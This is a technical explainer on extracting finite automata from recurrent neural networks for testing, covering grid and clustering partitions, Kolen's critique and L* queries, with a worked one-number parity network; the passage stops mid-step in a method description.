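# Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks for coverage and testing

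## What an extracted automaton is and why a tester would want one

Automaton extraction means building a finite-state machine that imitates a trained neural network. The network is usually a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it moves among a fixed, finite set of states. Researchers have noted this resemblance since 1989, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026). In 1991 and 1992, Giles and colleagues proposed the first method for turning a network into an automaton, which groups similar hidden states and treats each group as one state.

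Those researchers wanted to understand what a network had learned. Testers took up the idea later, for a different reason. *DeepCruiser* (2018), a testing method for RNNs, builds an abstract model of states and transitions from the network and measures how much of that model a set of test inputs exercises, an approach borrowed from ordinary software testing. Automata appeal to testers because they have known for decades how to work with finite-state machines. It is harder to establish what they can conclude from the automaton, because that depends on how closely it matches the network and how closely the network matches the task its makers had in mind.

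### The network as a machine with too many states

An RNN that gives yes-or-no answers has two parts. The update function *g* computes the next hidden state from the current one and the next input symbol, so that *h*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), starting from a fixed *h*₀. The classifier *f* maps the last hidden state to "accept" or "reject". In the oldest design, the Elman network, *g* applies tanh to a weighted sum of the hidden state and the input. The LSTM and the GRU, which are later and more widely used, add learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each step.

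Once training has fixed the weights, the same word (any finite sequence of symbols) always leads to the same hidden state and the same answer. Weiss (2021), in *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, treats the network's hidden states as the states of an automaton, *h*₀ as the initial state, and the classifier as the rule that sorts states into accepting and rejecting ones. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples*, call the network a deterministic, though possibly infinite, automaton, because a new word can always lead to a vector that no earlier word has reached. On a real computer, finite precision makes the number of possible states finite but still enormous. A network with 50 hidden numbers of 32 bits each has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible hidden states.

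Most of those states may be redundant. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes parity, meaning whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, by adding up its inputs and taking the remainder on division by 2. Its hidden state can be 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, but the answer depends only on whether that number is odd.

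### Finite automata and minimality

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a word if reading the word from the initial state ends in an accepting state. A set of words is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those words. For example, parity, the set of binary words with an odd number of 1s, is regular. A DFA for parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches states on each 1, stays in the same state on each 0, and accepts if it ends in "odd".

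Many languages are not regular. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a machine has to remember how many are open, and that number has no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues point out that some RNN architectures can count in this way, so a DFA may not be able to represent the network's language, and extraction can then give only an approximation.

Many different DFAs accept the same regular language, so it matters which one a tester has. The minimal DFA is the one with the fewest states. In it, two prefixes (beginnings of words) lead to different states if some continuation leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. Otherwise, they lead to the same state. For parity, the prefixes 1 and 0100 share a state because any continuation gives both the same answer. The prefixes 1 and 11 need different states because their answers differ before anything is added. This test uses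 only the answers, not the hidden vectors, so it also applies to a network with infinitely many hidden states.

Trained networks tend to carry more states than they need. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained an RNN with 100 hidden units on every parity sequence up to length 10. They treated each distinct hidden vector as a state and recorded which state each symbol led to. The resulting automaton was finite and correct, but it had far more than two states until a standard minimisation algorithm merged the equivalent ones and produced the familiar two-state machine. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, found similar redundancy in a network whose hidden states fell into 8 clusters, which minimised to 5 states. A tester who counts states needs to know whether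 the count was taken before or after minimisation.

### What testers do with a state machine

For systems whose response depends on earlier events, conventional testing begins with a model in which nodes stand for states and edges for transitions. *CTAL TA Syllabus v4.0* (2025), written for test analysts by ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, describes how to use one. The model gives the tester a coverage universe, which is a list of items fixed in advance, and a test suite covers some share of them. The items may be states, single transitions or sequences of consecutive transitions. The parity automaton has 2 states, 4 transitions and 8 pairs of consecutive transitions, and the word 0101 alone takes all 4 transitions. Covering longer sequences is a stricter requirement, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with their length.

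The same model can serve as a test oracle because it can predict outputs. Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. To use a state machine as an oracle, the tester picks a path through the machine, feeds the symbols along that path to the real system, and checks that the system's output matches the machine's.

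An RNN comes with no list of states and transitions to cover and no predicted outputs to compare against. Code coverage is of little use, because the network runs the same update at every step, and a test that contains each symbol once usually executes all the code. Weiss and colleagues note that no finite description of the network's states and transitions is available in advance. Developers typically have labelled examples but no specification, and the examples give the correct output only for the words that were labelled.

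Extraction fills both gaps at once, but the resulting model is unusual. ISTQB asks the tester to make sure that the model represents the *expected* behaviour of the system, whereas an extracted automaton represents, at best, the network's actual behaviour. Where the two differ, the network has a bug, and a perfectly faithful automaton will contain it too.

### A network with one number

For example, one very small network has a single number *h* as its hidden state, which starts at 0. Input 0 leaves *h* unchanged, and input 1 replaces it with 0.95 − 0.9*h*. The network accepts a word if *h* is greater than 0.6 at the end. Its makers meant it to accept exactly the words with an odd number of 1s.

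Grazzi and colleagues give the exact recurrence for parity, in which reading a 1 replaces *h* by 1 − *h*, so that *h* alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely. The network above is a slightly flawed version that uses −0.9 and 0.95 in place of −1 and 1. Reading a 0 leaves *h* unchanged, so *h* depends only on the number of 1s read so far.

| Number of 1s | *h* | Network | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
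| 0 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0.950 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.095 | reject | reject |
| 3 | 0.865 | accept | accept |
| 4 | 0.172 | reject | reject |
| 5 | 0.795 | accept | accept |
| … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 0.603 | accept | accept |
| 16 | 0.407 | reject | reject |
| 17 | 0.583 | **reject** | accept |
| 18 | 0.425 | reject | reject |
| 19 | 0.568 | **reject** | accept |

The update leaves only 0.5 unchanged, since 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Each further 1 moves *h* to the other side of 0.5 and reduces its distance from 0.5 by a tenth, so after *n* ones, *h* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (−0.9)ⁿ. When *n* is even, *h* is below 0.5 and the network correctly rejects. When *n* is odd, *h* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is above 0.6 only while 0.9ⁿ is above 0.2. At 15 ones 0.9ⁿ is about 0.206, and at 17 it is about 0.167. So the network is wrong on every word with an odd number of 1s from 17 up, and right on all other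 words.

Tests on words of length 16 or less will not find this failure, because the network classifies all 131,071 of them (counting the empty word) correctly. At length 17 it fails on only one of 131,072 words, the one made entirely of 1s. At length 100 it fails on almost exactly half of all words, which is no better than rejecting every word.

The exact language of the network is thus the set of words in which the number of 1s is odd and at most 15. Its minimal DFA needs 16 states to track the count from 0 to 15, and one more for "16 or more", from which no continuation leads to acceptance. No two of these 17 states can merge, because the longest further run of 1s that ends in acceptance from a count of *k* has length 15 − *k*, which is different for each count. The hidden state takes infinitely many values as the network reads 1s, but 17 states are enough to describe the network's behavior,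 and 2 are enough to describe the language it was meant to recognize.

This fault also occurs in recent architectures. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained thirteen recurrent architectures on parity with sequences of up to 60 symbols, then found the longest sequences, up to 1,000 symbols, on which accuracy stayed at 90% or more. For Mamba-3, a recent design, the limit was 200 symbols for the best single-layer version and 300 for the best two-layer version. A plain two-layer linear RNN reached 100. The older tanh network and several of the newer designs reached 1,000.

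Their explanation fits the one-number network well. They study affine updates, which multiply the hidden state by one term and add another, where both terms depend only on the input symbol. They prove that an affine update that preserves its states exactly cannot also correct errors in the directions that separate those states. With the exact recurrence, two 1s in a row leave *h* unchanged, including any error in it. With a multiplier of −0.9, two 1s take *h* to 0.095 + 0.81*h*. This shrinks errors, but it shrinks the gap between "even" and "odd" at the same rate, until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. A nonlinear update such as tanh can pull *h* back towards either of two separate values, though training does not always produce this behaviour.

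Even networks with nonlinear updates and perfect scores can fail on very long strings. Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested an LSTM that had learned a regular language from strings of at most 100 symbols, and it began to make mistakes at around 300,000 symbols. Networks they trained with noise in the hidden layer were still fully accurate at a million. Casey proved in 1996 that if an RNN *robustly* models a regular language, it must organise its hidden states like the automaton for that language. But a network can pass every test its developers ran without being robust in this sense, and then the theorem does not apply.

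Suppose a tester has the exact 17-state automaton for the one-number network. The word 01 repeated 17 times takes all 34 of its transitions. The network wrongly rejects this word, so covering the extracted automaton triggers the fault. The word 0101 covers the whole of the intended two-state automaton, but the network classifies it correctly. The 17-state automaton is useless as an oracle here because it also rejects the long word. To recognize the bug, the tester must know from another source that the network should accept words with an odd number of 1s.

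### The Tomita grammars

In most experiments in this field, that outside knowledge is available because researchers choose the language first and then train a network on it. They usually choose from a set of seven regular languages that Tomita published in 1982. Weiss and colleagues present these languages over the alphabet of 0 and 1. The state counts below include the dead-end rejecting state if the language has one.

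| Grammar | Words it contains | States in minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s anywhere after it | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 5 |

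*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the popularity of these grammars partly to their true automata being known, which means an extracted automaton can be compared with the right answer. With ordinary data, we may not know what the true automaton is, or whether one exists. The same study says the automata have three to six states, one more at each end of the range than in the table, and *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) warns that the definitions vary slightly between papers. Anyone comparing two sets of results should check that they concern the same seven languages.

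The Tomita grammars are still used as a benchmark, though they are now an easy one. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), which presents an extraction algorithm for very large or even infinite alphabets, begins its evaluation with networks trained on them. Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU for each grammar and recovered all seven automata correctly, in under a second each. The hardest part was training the networks. Their first network for grammar 6 reached only 78% accuracy on held-out data, so they had to train another. They call the grammars quite simple and go on to larger, randomly generated automata. Success on the Tomita grammars shows rather little about how a method would handle networks of practical size, although a method that fails on them is probably not worth pursuing.

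A tester who wants to use an extracted automaton has to do four things in order. The first is to extract it, either by dividing the hidden-state space into regions or by querying the network. The second is to check how closely it agrees with the network, since a careless extraction from the one-number network could easily return the two-state parity machine and miss the fault. The third, which makes sense only after that check, is to measure how many of the automaton's states and transitions the tests cover. The last is to judge whether the network's outputs on those tests are right.

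## Extracting an automaton by dividing up the hidden states

The oldest extraction methods treat groups of similar hidden states as automaton states. When a trained RNN reads many words, the hidden vectors recorded after each symbol often form clumps. Drawing borders around the clumps partitions the hidden-state space into finitely many regions. Each region becomes a state, and running the network forward from each region gives the transitions. The methods differ mainly in how they draw the partition.

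Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland made this observation in 1989, with networks trained to predict the next symbol of a string. They concluded, according to Omlin and Giles in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), that clusters of hidden activations can represent the states of the automaton that generated the strings. Two groups at a 1991 conference presented ways to build the automaton itself. Watrous and Kuhn demonstrated theirs on simple languages of 0s and 1s in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Giles, Miller and colleagues described theirs in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and followed it with a journal paper, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). In 1993 Zeng, Goodman and Smyth built the partition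 into the network before training it.

Much of this early work used the network to discover an unknown language from examples. The extraction counted as a success if the automaton captured the language, whether or not it matched the network. A tester needs an automaton that matches the network, and this difference affects how to interpret nearly all the early results.

### Cutting each dimension into intervals

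In 1996, Omlin and Giles set out what became the standard procedure. Their networks keep every hidden number between 0 and 1. For a network with *N* hidden numbers, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Cut the range of each number into *q* equal intervals, which divides the hidden-state space into *q*ᴺ boxes. Omlin and Giles call *q* the quantization level.
2. Find the box that contains the starting vector *h*₀. This box becomes the automaton's initial state, and it is accepting if the network accepts at *h*₀.
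3. From *h*₀, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet and note which box the new vector lands in. A box that the search has not visited before becomes a new state, and the vector that first reached it represents it from then on. A box that the search has already visited only gains an incoming transition.
4. Repeat step 3 from each new representative, in order of discovery (breadth-first), until every state has a transition for every symbol.
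5. Minimise the result.

Each box takes its classification and its outgoing transitions from a single vector. The search ignores boxes it never reaches. In Omlin and Giles's worked example, which has two hidden numbers and *q* = 3, the search visits six of the nine boxes, and the resulting automaton minimises to the one for words without 000.

In the one-number network described earlier, the hidden number *h* starts at 0, each 1 replaces it with 0.95 − 0.9*h*, and the network accepts when *h* is above 0.6. With *q* = 2 there is one border, at 0.5. The search starts at 0, in the lower half, where the network rejects. Reading a 0 changes nothing, and reading a 1 leads to 0.95, in the upper half, where the network accepts. From there a 0 again changes nothing, and a 1 leads to 0.095, back in the lower half. Both states now have all their transitions, so the search ends after looking at three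 values of *h*. It returns the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s, as the network's makers intended, although the network itself computes something different.

With *q* = 20 the intervals are 0.05 wide. Each of the first ten 1s leads to a new interval, so the search creates a state for each count from 0 to 10. The eleventh 1 takes *h* to 0.657, which falls in the interval from 0.65 to 0.70. That interval already has a representative, 0.694, the value after nine 1s, so the search draws a transition back to that state and stops. The automaton has 11 states, alternately rejecting and accepting, and minimisation merges them into the same two as before.

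The fault disappears at that last transition. The network accepts when six more 1s follow the first nine, making 15, but rejects when six more follow the first eleven, making 17. The two vectors therefore belong to different states of any automaton that matches the network. But they are only 0.037 apart and fall in the same interval, so one of them represents both.

| *q* | States found | States after minimising | Automaton matches the network? |
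|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 20 | 11 | 2 | no |
| 40 | 18 | 17 | yes |

A finer grid solves the problem here. At *q* = 40, the search reaches 17 ones before it revisits an interval, and the result minimises to the correct 17-state automaton. But a tester who got the same small automaton at *q* = 2 and then at *q* = 20 has little reason to try 40.

### Automata that outperform their networks

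Different values of *q* often give different automata. Omlin and Giles recommend trying *q* = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keeping the first automaton that classifies the whole training set correctly. In their experiments this was also the smallest consistent automaton, and they suspected that larger ones overfit the training data. For the one-number network, the rule stops at *q* = 2 with any training set of words up to 16 symbols long.

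They tested the rule on a randomly generated language whose minimal DFA has 10 states, training 25 networks with eight hidden neurons on each of five training sets. The networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified an average of 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000, while the automata that the rule selected misclassified 0.02%. This is an excellent result for someone who wants to recover the language, but it also means that the automata and the networks disagreed on at least about 4.5% of those strings. The other consistent automata, which the rule discards, misclassified an average of 4.41%. This is close to the networks' rate, though these automata and the networks may not have made the same errors.

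Giles and colleagues had seen the same thing in 1991, also with a random 10-state language. They looked for the smallest automaton that kept reappearing across networks and values of *q*. One 10-state automaton appeared at *q* = 2 for a network with ten hidden neurons, and at *q* = 2, 3 and 4 for a network with six. The other values of *q* gave automata that all differed and usually had more than 100 states. The recurring automaton was exactly right, while the networks it came from made a few errors on strings of up to 15 symbols.

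A far larger gap appears in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), which used clustering instead of a grid. They trained a network on Tomita's grammar 4, the words without 000. After 70 passes through the training data, it classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly, but fewer than 1% of strings of length 200. The automaton they extracted from it classified all of these correctly, so the two disagreed on more than 99% of the long strings. Almost every random string of that length contains 000, so the network was accepting nearly everything it should have rejected, an error the automaton did not reproduce.

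Wang and colleagues suggest that extracted automata might help networks handle long sequences, which is a sensible way to repair a network. In testing, though, an automaton that performs better than its network is a problem, because it hides the network's faults from a tester who takes it as a description of the network.

### State explosion

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of hidden dimensions. Eight neurons give 256 boxes at *q* = 2 and 100 million at *q* = 10. Omlin and Giles argued that the search stays feasible because it visits only a small part of the space, and this was true for networks of that size.

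The argument depends on vectors that behave alike landing in the same box, which becomes less likely as dimensions are added. Two vectors end up in different boxes if even one of their numbers falls on opposite sides of a border. If ten of a network's hidden numbers each stay near a border while the network is in effectively one logical state, that state can occupy as many as 1,024 boxes, and the search explores each as a new state. Minimisation would merge the duplicates, but it can only begin once the search has finished.

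Weiss and colleagues tried the method in 2018 on the GRU networks they were using to test their own method. They set *q* = 2, the coarsest grid possible, and allowed 1,000 seconds for each network. Even their smallest network had 2⁵⁰ possible boxes, about a thousand trillion. The extractions did not finish in that time, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. Because so many transitions were missing, the share of words of length 1,000 that these automata could process tended to zero.

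On the words they could process, the partial automata often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. This might mean that splitting each dimension in two is fine enough to capture what the network does. Weiss and colleagues also suggest that there were so many boxes that nearly every vector may have had its own, in which case the automaton would reproduce the network's behaviour on words it had already seen but generalise very little.

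### Clustering the visited states

A grid divides the whole space, including the parts the network never uses. Clustering avoids this by starting from vectors the network has produced. The usual algorithm is k-means, which places *k* centres among the recorded vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The automaton then has at most *k* states, however many dimensions the hidden state has. Coverage tools for RNNs later adopted both methods, often laying the grid over only a few dimensions, each a combination of the original ones.

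There are several ways to get transitions between clusters. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, describe a contest in extracting simpler models from trained networks, for which they supplied a k-means program as a baseline. The program sets the network's hidden state to each cluster's centre, feeds in each symbol, and records which cluster the resulting state falls in. The centre is an average, so it may be a vector that no word leads to. Wang and colleagues instead counted the moves between clusters that occurred while the network read real strings. For each cluster and symbol they kept only the most frequent move, so they would drop a rare move that leads to a fault.

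The user must also choose *k*. If it is smaller than the number of states in the minimal automaton, extraction cannot succeed. Even a slightly larger *k* can force vectors with different futures into one cluster, which then appears to lead to two different clusters on the same symbol. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on each Tomita grammar and extracted an automaton from each network with every *k* from 3 to 15. They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton classified the test strings correctly, so their success rates again measure recovery of the language. Of the 130 attempts per grammar, all succeeded for grammar 1 and half for grammar 3, with an average of 75% over the seven grammars. Some failures on grammar 3 were inevitable because it needs five states and the trials included *k* = 3 and *k* = 4. Accuracy was generally poor below *k* = 8 and much better above it.

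A larger *k* may not be enough on harder languages. Weiss and colleagues tried k-means with up to 100 clusters on two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets, and got automata that roughly handled nesting to a depth of three but also accepted some unbalanced words. The automaton they extracted from a network trained on simple email addresses rejected every word, even though half of the training words they used to collect hidden states were valid addresses.

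The choice of input words matters as much as the choice of *k*. The one-number network gets every word of up to 16 symbols right, so if a tester records hidden states only on those words, no value of *k* can produce a cluster that represents the fault.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued early on, in *Fool's Gold*, that this approach is unsound in principle, not just hard to tune. The paper points out that automata theory distinguishes states by their continuations, as in the minimal DFA. A partition instead groups vectors that are close together, and two vectors that are close at one moment may still lead to different behavior on the same later input.

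Kolen showed how badly this can go by constructing a network with three hidden units and starting it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the border between the two outputs. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region in which the network operates. Small differences grow exponentially in such a chaotic system, so vectors from one region eventually go to different regions on the same input, and the deterministic network appears to behave randomly. Making the regions smaller only delays this.

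In a further argument, Kolen imagines a dot on a spinning wheel and an observer who checks it at regular intervals, recording whether it is on the left or the right. The record repeats a run of *r*s followed by a run of *l*s of about the same length. The pairs of runs from wheels of every speed form a language that, like balanced brackets, is not regular. If the observer divides the circle into three zones instead of two, the language falls into a more complex class. The wheels are the same in both cases, so the complexity comes from how the observer divided the circle. On this view, an automaton extracted from a network may be finite because of the partition. Blair and Pollack (1995) make a related point in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* about trained networks, which can also acquire non-regular languages.

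Wang and colleagues tried to answer Kolen's objection by experiment. They trained ten networks per grammar from random initial hidden vectors and found that, with a large enough *k*, the initial vector made little difference to extraction. This does not fully answer the objection, because Kolen's concern was that two nearby vectors within one trained network can drift apart, and the experiment compared separate networks trained from different starting points. It does suggest that well-trained networks on the Tomita grammars are seldom chaotic. The one-number network is not chaotic either, since any two values of *h* move closer together with each 1, but the grid still failed on it because two close values led to different outputs for the same remaining input.

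Other researchers changed the network. At classification time, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the smooth activation function with a step function, so each hidden number can take only a fixed set of values. Das and Mozer made clustering part of training, on the assumption that the true state is discrete and that inaccurate weights have blurred it. Kolen was unimpressed by the step function, which forces the states to be discrete as a digital circuit does, and pointed out that efficient algorithms for learning regular languages already existed. Changing the network has a more practical drawback for testers, who usually need to test a network that somebody else has trained and intends to use, because the altered network is a different system.

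Kolen made an exception for work whose goal is to design a finite-state machine. The network's actual dynamics may not matter there, because the network is "thrown away once the FSM is extracted". Much of the early work fits this description fairly well, but testing does not, because the network is put into service and the automaton is discarded.

### Testing the clustering hypothesis

For decades the claim that hidden states form meaningful clusters rested on small experiments. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) called this claim the clustering hypothesis and tested it on a much larger scale in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They used 59 regular languages whose automata had up to 12 states, 54 of them randomly generated and the rest taken from earlier studies. For each language they trained four kinds of network (two versions of the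 Elman network, LSTMs and GRUs) in three sizes, training each combination twice. They kept the 1,350 of these 1,416 networks that were at least 80% accurate.

Because they knew the minimal automaton for every language, they could run each word through the network and the automaton side by side. This labels every hidden vector with the automaton state that goes with it. A good cluster contains vectors with only one label. Their measure of how far a cluster falls short, its *ambiguity*, is the entropy of its labels:

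amb = − Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the cluster's vectors that carry label *i*, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states in the minimal automaton. The score ranges from 0, when all the cluster's vectors have the same label, to 1, when every label has an equal share. If the automaton has four states and a cluster is split evenly between two of them, the score is 0.5. The score for a whole clustering is the average over its clusters, weighted by cluster size.

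The k-means results depend heavily on *k*, which the table gives as a multiple of *n*, the number of states in the minimal automaton.

| Clusters | Networks clustered perfectly | Mean ambiguity | Worst ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 49 (4%) | 0.395 | 0.93 |
| 2*n* | 209 (15%) | 0.200 | 0.92 |
| 4*n* | 432 (32%) | 0.068 | 0.90 |
| 6*n* | 629 (47%) | 0.032 | 0.88 |
| 8*n* | 783 (58%) | 0.018 | 0.67 |

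With one cluster per state, k-means almost never works, which fits the earlier evidence that trained networks have more states than they need. With eight clusters per state, it works perfectly for 58% of the networks and quite well for most of the others, but the worst case improves much more slowly than the average. At 0.67, an analyst can learn rather little from the clusters about which state the network is in. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving cannot rely on the clustering hypothesis alone.

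They also found that the hidden vectors usually contain the information even where k-means misses it. Logistic regression, trained to predict the correct labels from the hidden vectors, separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks, but a tester doesn't have those labels. Mean shift, another clustering algorithm, needs no labels and did even better at its finest setting, with perfect scores for 1,331 networks. But it used up to 1,448 clusters for about 2,500 vectors, and a cluster of one or two vectors can hardly be ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues suspected the same of their enormous grids.

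In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues followed step by step, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. Clustering is therefore probably least reliable on inaccurate networks, the ones a tester most needs to understand. Ambiguity is also measured against labels that come from the language, so even a perfect score does not mean that the clusters describe the network. In the one-number network, two clusters with a border at 0.5 would separate odd counts of 1s from even ones on words of any length. Their ambiguity against the intended automaton would be zero, but they would still miss the fault, because the hidden state tracks parity correctly and only the classifier goes wrong.

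### Clustering on real data

Researchers still extract automata by clustering, now using data from real languages as well as artificial ones. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, from January 2026, uses k-means to build transducers, which are automata that write output as they read. One task is inflection, such as turning "run" plus a set of grammatical tags into "runs". On several languages, the extracted transducers performed nearly as well as handwritten ones, which took around forty hours each to write. For Cebuano, both were 86.5% accurate, but the extracted transducer had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30. Accuracy was much lower for predicting pronunciation from spelling, between 6% and 60%, partly because the sound of a letter often depends on letters that the network has not yet read.

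The method trains the network with a penalty that encourages hidden states to settle at fixed points, and the finished transducer replaces the network, so this is Kolen's exception again. It collects hidden states from artificial strings as well as the training data. Leaving out the artificial strings lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation datasets in that comparison, which shows how much a clustered automaton depends on the strings used to build it.

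The same work uses plain Elman networks, on the grounds that gated networks such as LSTMs and GRUs keep information about the whole history, which makes extraction harder. The evidence on this is mixed. In experiments by Muškardin and colleagues, GRUs gave the clearest clusters of any architecture. A GRU's next hidden state also depends only on its current hidden state and the next symbol, as in an Elman network.

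After running k-means, the 2026 method checks each cluster for conflicts. If vectors in one cluster lead to different clusters or different outputs on the same symbol, and each alternative occurs often enough, it trains a small classifier to split the cluster. This addresses a weakness that Weiss and colleagues identified in both grids and k-means, which fix the partition before extraction begins and cannot detect when it is too coarse. The splitting step is modelled on their remedy, which refines the partition only when a specific word shows that it is wrong.

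## Extracting an automaton by querying the network

A tester can also build the automaton by running the network on well-chosen words and looking only at its outputs. In principle this is enough, because the states of a minimal DFA depend only on which words the network accepts. The L* algorithm, from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), builds such a DFA for any regular language. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues applied L* to trained RNNs, as far as they knew for the first time. They used the hidden states only to check whether a proposed automaton was correct, which can't be established from the network's outputs alone.

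L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query submits a word and returns whether it is in the language. An equivalence query submits an automaton and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a word the automaton classifies wrongly. When the answers come from a trained network, the language is the set of words the network accepts, which may differ from the language its makers intended. A correct run of L* therefore reproduces the network's faults.

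### The observation table

L* keeps the answers in a table whose rows are prefixes and whose columns are suffixes. The cell for prefix *u* and suffix *v* holds 1 if the network accepts the word *uv*, and 0 otherwise. The upper rows hold one prefix for each state found so far. The lower rows hold the same prefixes extended by one symbol and determine the transitions.

Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because their answers differ for the continuation in at least one column. If their rows are the same, L* treats them as one state for now, though a suffix not yet in the table may still separate them. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) describes a version of the algorithm that runs as follows.

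1. Start with the empty word, ε, as the only state prefix and the only suffix. Fill in the table with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, which means that every lower row equals some upper row. If a lower row has no match, its prefix leads to a new state. Move it to the upper rows, add its one-symbol extensions below, fill in the new cells and check again.
3. Once the table is closed, read off the hypothesis. Each upper row is a state, and ε is the initial one. A state accepts if its cell in the ε column is 1. From the state with prefix *u*, symbol *a* leads to the state whose row equals the row of *ua*.
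4. Submit the hypothesis as an equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, add suffixes of it as new columns and return to step 2.

Some versions let two upper rows be equal. These versions need a further check, called consistency, that equal rows stay equal when any one symbol is appended to both.

Every counterexample adds at least one state to the automaton. Suppose L* replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the prefixes of the states they reach in the hypothesis, and runs the network on each result. The network's output on the fully replaced word matches the hypothesis, so it differs from the output on the original word and must change at some step. The part of the word left unreplaced after that step is a suffix that separates two prefixes whose rows in the table were equal. Adding this suffix as a column leaves a row without a match, and that row becomes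 a new state.

L* adds only states that the minimal DFA needs, so the automaton it builds never has more states than that DFA. If the language is regular and all the answers are correct, L* therefore ends with the minimal DFA. It runs in time polynomial in the number of states in that DFA, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### L* on the one-number network

The one-number network accepts exactly the words in which the number of 1s is odd and at most 15. L* begins with rows for ε and its extensions, 0 and 1. The row for 0 matches the row for ε, but the row for 1 does not, so L* makes 1 a second state and adds its extensions, 10 and 11, to the table. The table is now closed.

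| Prefix | Role | Suffix ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | state | 0 |
| 1 | state | 1 |
| 0 | extension | 0 |
| 10 | extension | 1 |
| 11 | extension | 0 |

These five membership queries give the two-state parity automaton, the same wrong result that the coarse grids gave. The shortest counterexample is the word of seventeen 1s, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects.

Suppose the equivalence query returns that word and L* adds all its suffixes, which are the runs of zero to seventeen 1s. The rows for ε and 11, which used to match, now differ in the column for fifteen 1s, because the network accepts fifteen 1s but rejects seventeen. So 11 becomes a state, and L* adds a row for 111. That row differs from the row for 1 in the column for fourteen 1s, so 111 becomes a state too, as does each longer run up to sixteen 1s. The network rejects every continuation of sixteen 1s, so that row is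 all zeros. The row for seventeen 1s is identical, and the table closes with 17 states.

This is the exact automaton of the network. L* found it using one counterexample and membership queries on 341 different words. It queried five of those words before receiving the counterexample and the other 336 afterward.

Adding every suffix makes the table wide, and most of the columns may be useless. Rivest and Schapire's refinement, which Stan and colleagues also describe, uses binary search to find one suffix that distinguishes a new state. In this example the search finds the run of fifteen 1s, which adds one state. The new three-state automaton still accepts every word with an odd number of 1s, so the same counterexample refutes it. Reaching 17 states takes 15 rounds with that word.

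### Why equivalence queries are hard

The tester answers a membership query by running the network once, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many words. If the network and the automaton both had finitely many states, a program could answer an equivalence query by stepping through them together until it had seen every reachable pair of states. But the network has no finite list of states, and Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, note that checking equivalence between an RNN and a DFA is undecidable in general.

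A tester can use random words instead, but how well this works depends on which words the tester draws. A thousand random words of length 17 would have less than a 1% chance of finding the fault in the one-number network, while ten of length 100 would almost certainly find it. A tester who does not know where the fault lies cannot know which length to try.

### Exploring a partition and a hypothesis together

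Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries using a partition of the hidden-state space. L* supplies the automaton, and the partition only helps to find counterexamples, whereas in the older methods the partition became the automaton. The partition starts as a single region covering the whole space and carries over from one equivalence query to the next.

1. Explore the network breadth-first from *h*₀, as Omlin and Giles did, following transitions only from the first vector to reach each region. Feed the same symbols to the hypothesis, and pair each region with the hypothesis state reached at the same time.
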